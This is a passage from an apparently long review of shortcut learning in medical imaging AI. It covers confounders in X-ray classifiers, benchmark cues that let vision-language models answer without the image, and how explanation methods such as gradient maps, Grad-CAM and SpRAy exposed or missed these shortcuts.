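The two models differed in many ways. Gale's team first trained a network to find the hip joint, cropped the image to it, and classified the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The New York classifier used the whole X-ray, including the edges, at 299 by 299. The Adelaide data had about twice as many training images and a fracture rate of 12%. Its patients came only from emergency departments, and people had partly checked its labels by hand. Badgeley and colleagues suspect that their New York classifier relied on the confounders partly because it had only 572 training images with a fracture.

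Their compression step probably mattered too. The ten numbers were the directions in which the X-rays varied most, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. A thin crack in a bone changes an image very little, so a method that keeps only the largest variation will tend to keep information about the scanner and lose the crack. The researchers accepted such simplifications so they could train and compare many models quickly. The fall to 0.52 therefore shows how completely a fracture classifier can depend on its context, but not how much such classifiers typically do. The Adelaide result is also a little weaker than it looks, because fewer variables were available for matching there.

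### Cues with no visible shape

Cropping to the joint removes a marker at the edge of the film, but not a property of the whole image, such as its contrast or sharpness. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied these two properties in chest X-ray collections for detecting COVID-19, in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. Both vary with the machine, its settings and the maker's image processing. A disease also appears on an X-ray as a pattern of contrast, so nobody can simply cut these cues out.

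The researchers trained networks to detect only the cues. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, split them randomly in half, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease, the network could learn only the alteration. They then tested each detector on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals in the same months. To pass, a detector had to score near 0.5 on the original images and near 1.0 after the researchers planted the cue in one group.

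On COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness detector separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81, although neither had been trained on images of COVID-19. Their AUCs on three other collections were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its internal test and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three other collections. The one trained on Henry Ford data had 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere. A developer who compared only the internal tests would have chosen the COVIDx classifier, which performed much worse on data from other collections.

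The detector experiments did not test whether the COVIDx classifier relied on contrast and sharpness. The classifier's perfect internal score suggests that other differences between the two groups helped it tell them apart.

The usual audits, which compare a model's accuracy across recorded groups such as men and women, also miss cues like these. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such audits cannot detect differences in the image signal that clinical logs don't record. Alarms that flag images unlike the training data can also miss subtle changes in how images are acquired.

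*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) notes that networks can also determine patients' sex and race from brain scans, though clinicians generally can't identify the features involved. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease exploit such cues. Such a classifier is at risk of error wherever the disease is distributed differently across sexes or ethnic groups than in its training data.

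### Why an external test can pass a model that will fail

A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors can treat it with a drain, which is easy to see on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a public reproduction of CheXNet trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then recorded whether a drain was present for every pneumothorax in the test set.

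The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Cases with a drain made up 80% of the total, so they dominated the overall figure. A weighted average of the two subgroup figures would be about 0.91, so the comparison groups were probably not identical. The paper calls this hidden stratification, where one label covers several unmarked subgroups and good results on a large subgroup hide poor results on a small one.

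Suppose a second hospital tests the model on its own X-rays. Its patients, scanners and staff are different, but its doctors also drain collapsed lungs, and most of its pneumothorax images were also taken after treatment. The model passes, again with an AUC of about 0.87, because the drain is a cue at both hospitals. Then the emergency department uses the model to find collapsed lungs that nobody has diagnosed yet. None of these patients has a drain, and the expected AUC is closer to 0.77.

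The scores would probably also be too low, as at the imaginary hospital that marks no images, because the model would count the missing drain as evidence against disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues stress that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the model is worst on the patients who most need it. The context assumption here is about the stage of care, and tests at ten more hospitals won't check it if all ten supply X-rays taken after treatment.

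### Why an external test can fail without a shortcut

A poor external result does not by itself prove that a model learned a shortcut. *Chest radiographs and machine learning* lists reasons why a model does worse in a new place, including differences in equipment, patients and the distribution of diseases, as well as overfitting.

A model's sensitivity depends on the mix of cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the Adelaide hip model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. At a hospital where half the fractures were subtle, its sensitivity would fall to about 94% because the model would be applying the same sound rule to harder cases.

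Models can also absorb a hospital's labelling habits. MURA is a public set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist who reviewed them found that the "abnormal" label covered 92% of the fractures but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. A network that they trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease, which is also hard to see. At a clinic whose radiologists do report degenerative disease, the model would appear to have got worse, because it would still be reproducing the reporting habits that had counted as correct at its training hospital.

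Shortcuts also overlap with legitimate differences between patient groups. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that scanner and hospital are associated with image artefacts, but also with disease prevalence, disease severity and referral patterns. A model that does worse on one scanner may have lost a shortcut it relied on, or the patients scanned there may be sicker.

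### Traces of the hospital in foundation models

Developers increasingly build on medical foundation models, which can pass site information on to everything built from them. The chest X-ray models that revealed the scanner's maker are one example, and pathology models, which classify microscope images of tissue, are another. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) uses a deliberately simple test that predicts an image's medical centre from the three images closest to it in the model's internal representation. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reports that all ten pathology models tested by de Jong and colleagues carried strong traces of the medical centre, and that a later study extended the result to 20 models and 34 centres. De Jong and colleagues also found that the models' errors were related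 to the centre, which is better evidence of reliance than the traces alone.

Traces of the hospital in a model may be weak evidence of what the model has learned. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) ran the same tests on brain-scan models, an untrained network and the raw images, and found that the hospital could be recognised even before pretraining. A test that recovers the hospital from a foundation model therefore needs an untrained network for comparison.

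### Vision-language models that answer without the image

A vision-language model pairs a language model with an image encoder and can answer written questions about an X-ray. Developers usually test these models with exam questions, and both the question and the list of possible answers may contain cues to the right answer. A model that relies on those cues may do worse in the clinic, where it has no list of answers to choose from.

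The simplest test is to remove the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions from two medical journals. The accuracy of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Since a written case history can legitimately reveal a diagnosis, the researchers also selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right without it, where guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong answers with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without the image dropped to 20%, so the original wrong answers had evidently been helping it. The questions are public, so the model may also have seen some of them in training.

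*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without any images. That ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%. On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without. Guessing would score 20%, so the model kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot.

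Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on the public questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's questions contain cues to their answers. It doesn't show that the larger models used the same cues, and the researchers say they do not claim that models never use images.

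Researchers asked models questions about images they had not attached, such as one about a fracture in a chest X-ray. On average, the models confidently described visual details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. In medical cases, the invented findings tended to indicate disease, so a failed upload could produce an alarming diagnosis.

Editing a cue gives better evidence of a shortcut than removing the whole image. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 306 questions in which the correct answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When they rewrote wrong answers to remove the difference, the accuracy of the models they tested fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong answers 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong answers 2.9 points less often. This suggests that they had been favoring longer, more detailed answers,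 and that the rewriting had not simply made the questions harder.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems whether a finding was present, then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A system that uses the image should change its answer mainly when the correct answer is the opposite. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Another model changed its answers about equally often after either swap. Three vision-language models and an image-only system did rely on the X-ray, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray showed the opposite.

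The choice of test questions could hide all this. In one part of the test the finding was always present, and a text-only model scored 91.8% there, more than the vision-language models that used the image. Answering yes every time would have scored 100%. On questions that needed the image, the best vision-language model beat the text-only one by 10.4 points. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

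These were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models do better. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik (2026) tested a range of models on image questions from Polish specialist exams in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, and only GPT-5.6 scored above their approximate human benchmark. As a group, the models still got more useful information from the question text than from the image, and they beat chance when given only the possible answers.

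Better questions can keep models from answering correctly without the image. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI questions, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to the 25% expected from guessing when the images were removed. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised accuracy on medical image questions while making the model less dependent on the image. Models trained this way on text alone did better on some benchmarks meant to require the image when they were given the wrong images than when they were given the right ones.

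## How have explanation methods exposed shortcuts?

Matching test patients on recorded variables showed that a hip fracture classifier depended on its hospital setting, but this method can't check unrecorded variables. Explanation methods work from the trained model and the image, so they can highlight a cue that appears in no database, such as a letter in the corner of an X-ray. Most of the shortcuts they have exposed in medical images were found with saliency maps, and what a reader can conclude from a map depends on how it is computed.

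### How a gradient map works

A classifier gives an image one score for each class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain the gradient map by starting from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values I₁, I₂ and so on:

score = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + b

When a model's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but it behaves almost like one for tiny changes to a particular image. Each pixel's weight is then the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, or how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter.

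To make the map, a program runs the image through the network, then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find the derivative of one class's score with respect to each pixel. Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. The program then takes the absolute value of each derivative, keeps the largest across the colour channels if there are several, and shades each pixel by the result.

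The map shows how sensitive the disease score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Suppose a marker's brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the network adds 4 points to the score per unit of brightness up to 0.5 and nothing beyond that. A fully bright marker adds 2 points, but dimming it slightly doesn't change the score, so its derivative is zero and the map leaves it blank. Dropping the minus signs also hides whether a shaded pixel counts for or against the disease. Simonyan and colleagues warn that a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

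### How Grad-CAM works

Gradient maps have another weakness, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, illustrate with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Pixel-level maps for "cat" and for "dog" looked nearly identical, so they could not show what separated one answer from the other. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead. This layer consists of many feature maps, small grids that each respond to some pattern and keep track of where in the image it occurs. The method has five steps:

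1. Run the image through the network and take the score of the chosen class, before the step that turns scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the derivative of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the derivatives within each feature map. The average is that map's weight, and it is large if the pattern raises the class score.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero.
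5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and lay it on top as a heat map.

Steps 3 and 4 in symbols, where A^k is the k-th feature map, Z is its number of cells and y is the class score:

weight_k = (1/Z) × sum over all cells of ∂y/∂A^k

heat map = max(0, sum over k of weight_k × A^k)

Grad-CAM does distinguish the cat from the dog, but its maps are coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had a grid of 14 by 14 cells. The pneumonia classifier of Zech and colleagues had a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covered a block of about 32 by 32 pixels, large enough to contain a whole marker and some of the tissue beside it.

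Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so its map for a class leaves out shortcuts that lower that class's score. For example, a marker from a hospital with little pneumonia lowers the pneumonia score, so it doesn't appear in the map for "pneumonia", although the model may depend on it as much as on a marker that raises the score. An auditor has to make a second map, for the opposite answer, to see it.

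Both methods show which parts of the image the score is sensitive to or supported by, but not which features of those parts matter. Zech and colleagues found that most individual regions of an NIH X-ray were enough to identify the hospital. A heat map centred on the lungs could therefore come from a model that recognises pneumonia or from one that recognises how a hospital processes its images.

### Horses, nurses and wolves

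The paper that introduced Grad-CAM reported a shortcut in a network trained to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search. The network did worse on new pictures than the researchers expected, and its Grad-CAM heat maps centred on faces and hair. Most of the doctors in the training pictures were men and most of the nurses were women, so the network had partly learned to recognise gender. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on new pictures improved.

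*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known find of this period. The researchers examined an older type of image classifier, a Fisher vector model, trained on a public collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and the test set, carried a photographer's copyright tag, and the classifier relied more on the tag than on the horse itself. The researchers confirmed this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognized a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse.

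The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Someone who looked at a few maps of horse pictures might have seen only untagged ones, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to survey thousands at once, which they call spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy. It takes these steps:

1. Compute a relevance map, a kind of saliency map, for every picture of a class, and shrink the maps to a common size.
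2. Measure how similar each pair of maps is. Call the similarity of maps i and j w_ij, and collect these numbers in a table W.
3. Add up each map's similarities to all the others, put the totals on the diagonal of an otherwise empty table D, and compute L = D − W.
4. Find the eigenvalues of L. If the maps fall into separate groups with no similarity between groups, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. With real data the values are only close to zero, and a jump after the fourth, say, suggests four groups.
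5. Look at examples from each group.

For the horse class, one group of maps placed the relevance on the horse and rider, while others placed it on the tag. The software sorted the maps, but a person still had to recognize that one group made no sense. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy again in 2026 and found that it struggles when the features are complex or when one group is very small. This is a serious limitation because a rare group of patients who lack the shortcut is often the one an auditor most needs to find.

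The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, which textbook accounts usually pair with the horses, was deliberately built with that flaw. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, to see whether people would notice that the model was bad. Their explanation method, LIME, hides random patches of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to find the patches that matter most. They showed 27 students ten of the model's predictions, first without the explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a likely feature rose from 12 to 25. The experiment shows that people can recognise an obvious shortcut when an explanation highlights it, but it gives no evidence that LIME would have led anyone to a shortcut that nobody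 had planted.

### COVID-19 detectors with two sources of images

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on a chest X-ray. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) thoroughly audited such models with explanation methods in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

COVID-19 was new and images of it were scarce, so developers took positive images from one collection and negative ones from another. DeGrave and colleagues followed the same approach. Their negative images were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH, published years before the pandemic. Their positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, 312 of them labelled as COVID-19. Every positive image came from a source that supplied almost none of the negative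 ones, which DeGrave and colleagues call near worst-case confounding.

They also built a second dataset that looked safer. Its 96,270 negative images were X-rays from PadChest, collected at one hospital in Valencia, and its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in the same region. The same research team had published both collections, but the collections covered different years and different hospitals.

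A model needed little or no information from the lungs to do well on these datasets. A rule that ranks images by source alone has an AUC of (1 + a − b)/2, where a is the share of positive images that come from a given source and b is the share of negative images that do. In the dataset made from the NIH and GitHub-COVID, all the positive images but only about 0.1% of the negative ones came from GitHub-COVID, so a is 1, b is about 0.001, and the AUC is above 0.999. In the Valencia dataset, the AUC is exactly 1.

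Developers had published instructions for building their models more often than the trained models themselves. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that one set of instructions can produce a whole range of models, because training is partly random. The team therefore built a representative network and trained many variants. The main one was a DenseNet-121, the same design that Zech and colleagues had used. They trained it on each dataset and tested it on held-out images from the same dataset and on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues give these AUCs, to which the last column adds a calculation:

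| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC | Share of the advantage over guessing that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH and GitHub-COVID | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

The paper's summary says that the models trained on the NIH and GitHub-COVID images lost half of their predictive performance, but it doesn't define "half". "About half" is fair if performance means how far the AUC is above 0.5, the score for guessing. That margin fell from 0.492 to 0.26 as the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76. The university's news story (Allen School, 2021) says that accuracy fell by half, a different claim that the AUCs don't support.

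DeGrave and colleagues tested two explanations other than shortcuts for the fall in performance. The first was that the network was large enough to memorise oddities, but the gap remained when they trained simpler models. The second was that the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently. The images from scientific papers probably showed visible disease, while Valencia's labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive in patients with clear lungs. When the researchers retrained the Valencia model, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, its external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

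### Maps of the COVID-19 detectors

DeGrave and colleagues did not use plain gradients or Grad-CAM. They used Expected Gradients, a method that corrects the blindness of a gradient map to a cue that has already had its full effect. It compares the X-ray with reference images, in this case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. A program blends each reference image gradually into the X-ray and computes the gradients at points along the way. For pixel i,

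attribution_i = average of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

where x is the X-ray, x′ is a reference image, f is the model's score, and the average runs over many reference images and many stages of blending. Take the marker that adds 4 points per unit of brightness up to 0.5. If the reference has no marker, the derivative is 4 over the first half of the blend and 0 over the second, so it averages 2. Multiplied by the change in brightness, which is 1, that gives 2 points, exactly what the marker had added. The sign survives too.

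The maps sometimes marked the lungs, so the networks may have learned something about the disease. They also frequently marked laterality markers, which differed in style between the positive and negative collections, and the arrows and other annotations that appeared only in GitHub-COVID. In one positive X-ray, the map marked the bottom corners, outside the lungs, most strongly. In another, it marked only the diaphragm.

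Radiologists don't routinely look at the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these areas probably reflected how patients stood and which side the X-ray was taken from. For the diaphragm and the heart, this is an interpretation. A map shows only that a region matters to the model, and a radiologist's knowledge is needed to judge that the region is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

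Other researchers had found that saliency maps of medical classifiers often miss the diseased area, and had blamed the maps. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the maps were right and the classifiers were ignoring the disease. To test this, they took 100 X-rays their model had classified as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest saliency with the corresponding pixels of an average positive image. This changed the model's score significantly more than replacing the same number of random pixels. The result supports the maps for this model, although the test checked the marked pixels only as a group.

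### Turning a negative X-ray into a positive one

A saliency map describes one image and can't show how that image would look if it belonged to the other class. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained a CycleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network, to edit X-rays. One network, G, turns negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and another, F, does the reverse. Each trains against a network that learns to tell edited images from real ones. Training also penalises G and F if an X-ray changes after passing through both, that is, if F(G(x)) differs from x. Without this penalty, G could replace an X-ray with a different patient's. Training one such system took about a week on a single graphics processor.

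The editors made the lungs more opaque when they turned a negative image into a positive one, as a radiologist would expect, and clearer when they did the reverse. They also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

These changes show how the two collections differ, but the CycleGAN learned them without access to the COVID-19 classifier, which might have ignored some of them. DeGrave and colleagues tested the edited images on the classifier, and it reliably assigned them to the new class, so the edits included enough of what it relied on to reverse its answer. But the edits changed lungs, markers and borders together, so the test can't show which of these changes caused the reversal.

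### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

To find out, the researchers changed one thing at a time. They swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. Because the shoulders tended to appear at the top edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones, they also moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners.

Pasting a patch into an X-ray can change a network's output whatever the patch contains, so the researchers repeated each edit 1,000 times with random patches of the same size as a control. The model's output is in log-odds, which are converted to probabilities below. The last column is calculated from the published p-values.

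| Edit | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray given the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | one in a million, then 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive X-ray given the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995%, then 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray with shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | one in 76,000, then 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

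A small piece of lettering shifted the model from near-certainty that a patient was healthy to roughly even odds. The study by Zech and colleagues lacked this kind of evidence, because they never changed a token to see whether the pneumonia score moved.

The model's answer did not change in the other two edits. The positive image still scored almost 99% without its original marker, so other features kept the score high. These could have been signs of disease or further cues such as the image edges. The main results also come from one pair of X-rays for the markers and one X-ray for the shoulders. The 1,000 random patches make it very unlikely that pasting itself caused the effect on those images, but measuring the effect across all patients would require the same swap on the whole test set.

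### Why the audit succeeded

The researchers had reason to suspect shortcuts before they made any maps. According to the Allen School, they reasoned that developers would lack data on such a new disease and so tend to mix sources, making it easy for a model to learn to recognise the dataset. They knew where each collection came from, and average images of the four collections differed in their markers and borders. Someone who had the same maps but didn't know the sources might have dismissed a highlighted diaphragm as ordinary anatomy.

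The researchers also looked at many images. Janizek said a system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only over many. They treated each map as a suggestion about what to edit next. The maps highlighted shoulders and markers, and the edits established that these changed the score.

The type of cue also made these shortcuts easier to expose. A marker has an outline, so a saliency map can highlight it and an experimenter can cut it out. A COVID-19 classifier could equally use the blur or contrast of a whole image, which have no specific location for a map to highlight. Researchers have since run controlled tests of how often saliency maps reveal different kinds of cues, including cues the person reading the map doesn't expect.

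### Explanation before clinical use

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that "explainable AI should be seen as a prerequisite to clinical deployment", mainly because an external test can miss a shortcut, such as a chest drain, that also works at the second site. The position of the shoulders was one such shortcut, since COVID-19-positive images in both datasets tended to show them near the top edge. A COVID-19 model could also use the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray as a shortcut, because networks trained to recognise these reached AUCs of at least 0.949 on both datasets.

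The makeup of the datasets suggests how much these cues could have helped. Men were over-represented among the positive images in both collections by about eight percentage points, so a model using only the patient's sex would have an AUC of about 0.54 in either. That accounts for little of the external AUC of 0.70 or 0.76. The direction of the X-ray could not have helped in external tests, because its link to a positive label in one dataset was reversed in the other. Front-to-back images, common for patients too ill to stand normally, made up 26% of GitHub-COVID and 40% of the NIH images, but 58% of Valencia's positive images and 5% of its negative ones.

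DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from recognising the disease. They reason that half of it disappeared at the other site and that some of the remainder depended on cues present at both sites. The maps and edits show that the networks used such cues, but nobody measured how much the cues contributed to the external score. An AUC also doesn't divide neatly into a part due to disease and a part due to shortcuts, so "minority" is an estimate.

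Anyone who knew that one collection held all the positive cases in the dataset made from NIH and GitHub-COVID images could have rejected the model without seeing an explanation map. Most of the team's practical advice in Physics World is about data. They recommend that each hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help list the likely confounders before anyone trains a model. The explanations identified specific cues, such as the position of the shoulders, that a table of data sources would not have shown.

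Better data did not remove the problem. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospitals, 8,337 of them positive. The models performed about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on patients from a hospital in Granada. They also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases. The drop in performance in Granada may be partly unrelated to shortcuts, since the Spanish collection included positive patients whose X-rays looked normal. Shortcuts may still have contributed, because the training data counted all X-rays from before 2019 as negative, and these could differ from later ones in equipment as well as in disease.

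A simpler use of explanation methods is to measure how much a model depends on anything outside the lungs. Haynes tested COVID-19 models with occlusion, which hides part of an image and records how the prediction changes. Networks trained first on everyday photographs and then on a small COVID-19 dataset, the usual approach, learned shortcuts and generalized poorly. Networks trained first on other chest X-rays depended less on areas outside the lungs and lost less accuracy on new datasets. The test doesn't require a guess about which cue a model uses, but it can't detect a cue within the lungs.

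Others have answered the call for explanation less thoroughly. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* (2024) cites DeGrave and colleagues on the limits of external tests, then presents gradient maps for five example scans from each of its two models, using the method of Simonyan and colleagues. The maps marked hazy patches and nodules in the lungs, both plausible signs of disease. Five maps that look right are weak evidence, because a few X-rays could also look ordinary in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues.

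### A rule that doctors could read

All of these methods explain a model after training because nobody can read its reasoning directly. Other models are readable by design, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one that exposed a dependence on hospital treatment.

In the 1990s, a research project trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another group in the project had trained a system that produces written rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

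The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was true in the data, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had made their risk low. Using the model would therefore have broken its context assumption that asthma patients get intensive care. As with the chest drain, an external test at a hospital with the same practice would have missed the problem.

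The project used logistic regression instead of the more accurate network. The researchers could have repaired the asthma rule alone, but they worried that the network had learned other patterns like it, which the rule-based system had missed and nobody could find by inspecting the network.

Caruana and colleagues later showed that a model can be readable and still accurate. Theirs predicts risk as a sum of separate terms:

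log-odds(death) = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + … + a few terms for pairs of variables

The algorithm learns each f as a curve, which a doctor can inspect on a graph. Trained on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients, the model performed as well as the best unreadable models the researchers tried. It again gave asthma a protective effect, but this time the effect had its own graph, so a doctor could question it and remove the term.

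This works because the inputs already have names. A model of medical records has a term for asthma, but an X-ray classifier receives tens of thousands of pixels, none of which is labelled "marker". Being able to read the terms also doesn't show which ones are wrong. The asthma effect drew attention because it contradicted what doctors knew. They would have had no reason to question a term that matched their expectations but was true only in the places where the data was collected.

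## Do explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

DeGrave and colleagues already distrusted their data when they drew saliency maps of their COVID-19 detectors, and the maps helped them work out which cues the detectors used. A hospital that receives a finished model usually has no such suspicion. Its staff can draw a map for any X-ray, but they don't know whether there is a cue to look for or what it would look like. To discover a cue, they need to get the guess from the explanation itself, rather than use the explanation to test a guess they already have.

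Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation methods can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They imagine an engineer who has to judge a finished network that detects knee arthritis on X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image. To see whether explanations would help her, the researchers deliberately built networks with shortcuts of this kind.

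### Building a model with a known flaw

The researchers used three collections of images. Hand X-rays show how mature a child's bones are, and the network had to sort them into five age groups. It also had to sort knee X-rays into arthritis grades from 0 to 4 and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The researchers added one of three cues to the training images of one class: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag always went with the pre-puberty group. They trained two kinds of network, a small one with six layers and a ResNet-50, which is a standard network with 50 layers.

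Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network uses it, so the researchers measured this with what they call a spurious score:

1. Take images that lack the cue and that the network assigns to some class other than the cue's class.
2. Add the cue to each of them.
3. Count the share that the network now assigns to the cue's class.

If 90 of 100 such hand X-rays move to the pre-puberty group once they carry the tag, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network flawed if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

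Because they knew what a flawed network relied on, they also knew what a perfect map of it would look like: it would mark the cue and nothing else. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On their reading, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 high similarity. They took three measurements:

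- **Known cue.** Give the flawed network an image with the cue, and compare its map with the perfect one. A high value is good.
- **Absent cue.** Give a flawed and a sound network the same ordinary image without the cue, and compare their two maps. A high value is bad, because an engineer who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm.** Give the sound network an image with the cue, and compare its map with the one that would be right for the flawed network. A high value is bad, because the map blames a cue that the network ignores.

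### Maps of flawed and sound networks

The researchers tested four kinds of saliency map. One was the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of an image. Integrated Gradients works like the Expected Gradients that DeGrave and colleagues used, but with a black image as its only reference. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each layer of the backward pass. For the hand X-rays, the results were:

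| Method | Tag, flawed network (high is good) | Tag, sound network (high is bad) | No tag, flawed against sound (high is bad) | Blur, flawed network (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

These maps give some help to someone who already suspects the tag, since they resemble the perfect map fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps of sound networks, which ignore the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 against that map. On the dog photographs, the gap between flawed and sound networks shrank to between 0.02 and 0.07 for three of the methods. It reversed for plain gradients, where the sound networks' maps scored 0.76 and the flawed networks' maps 0.71. An engineer who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't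 be sure whether her network relies on it.
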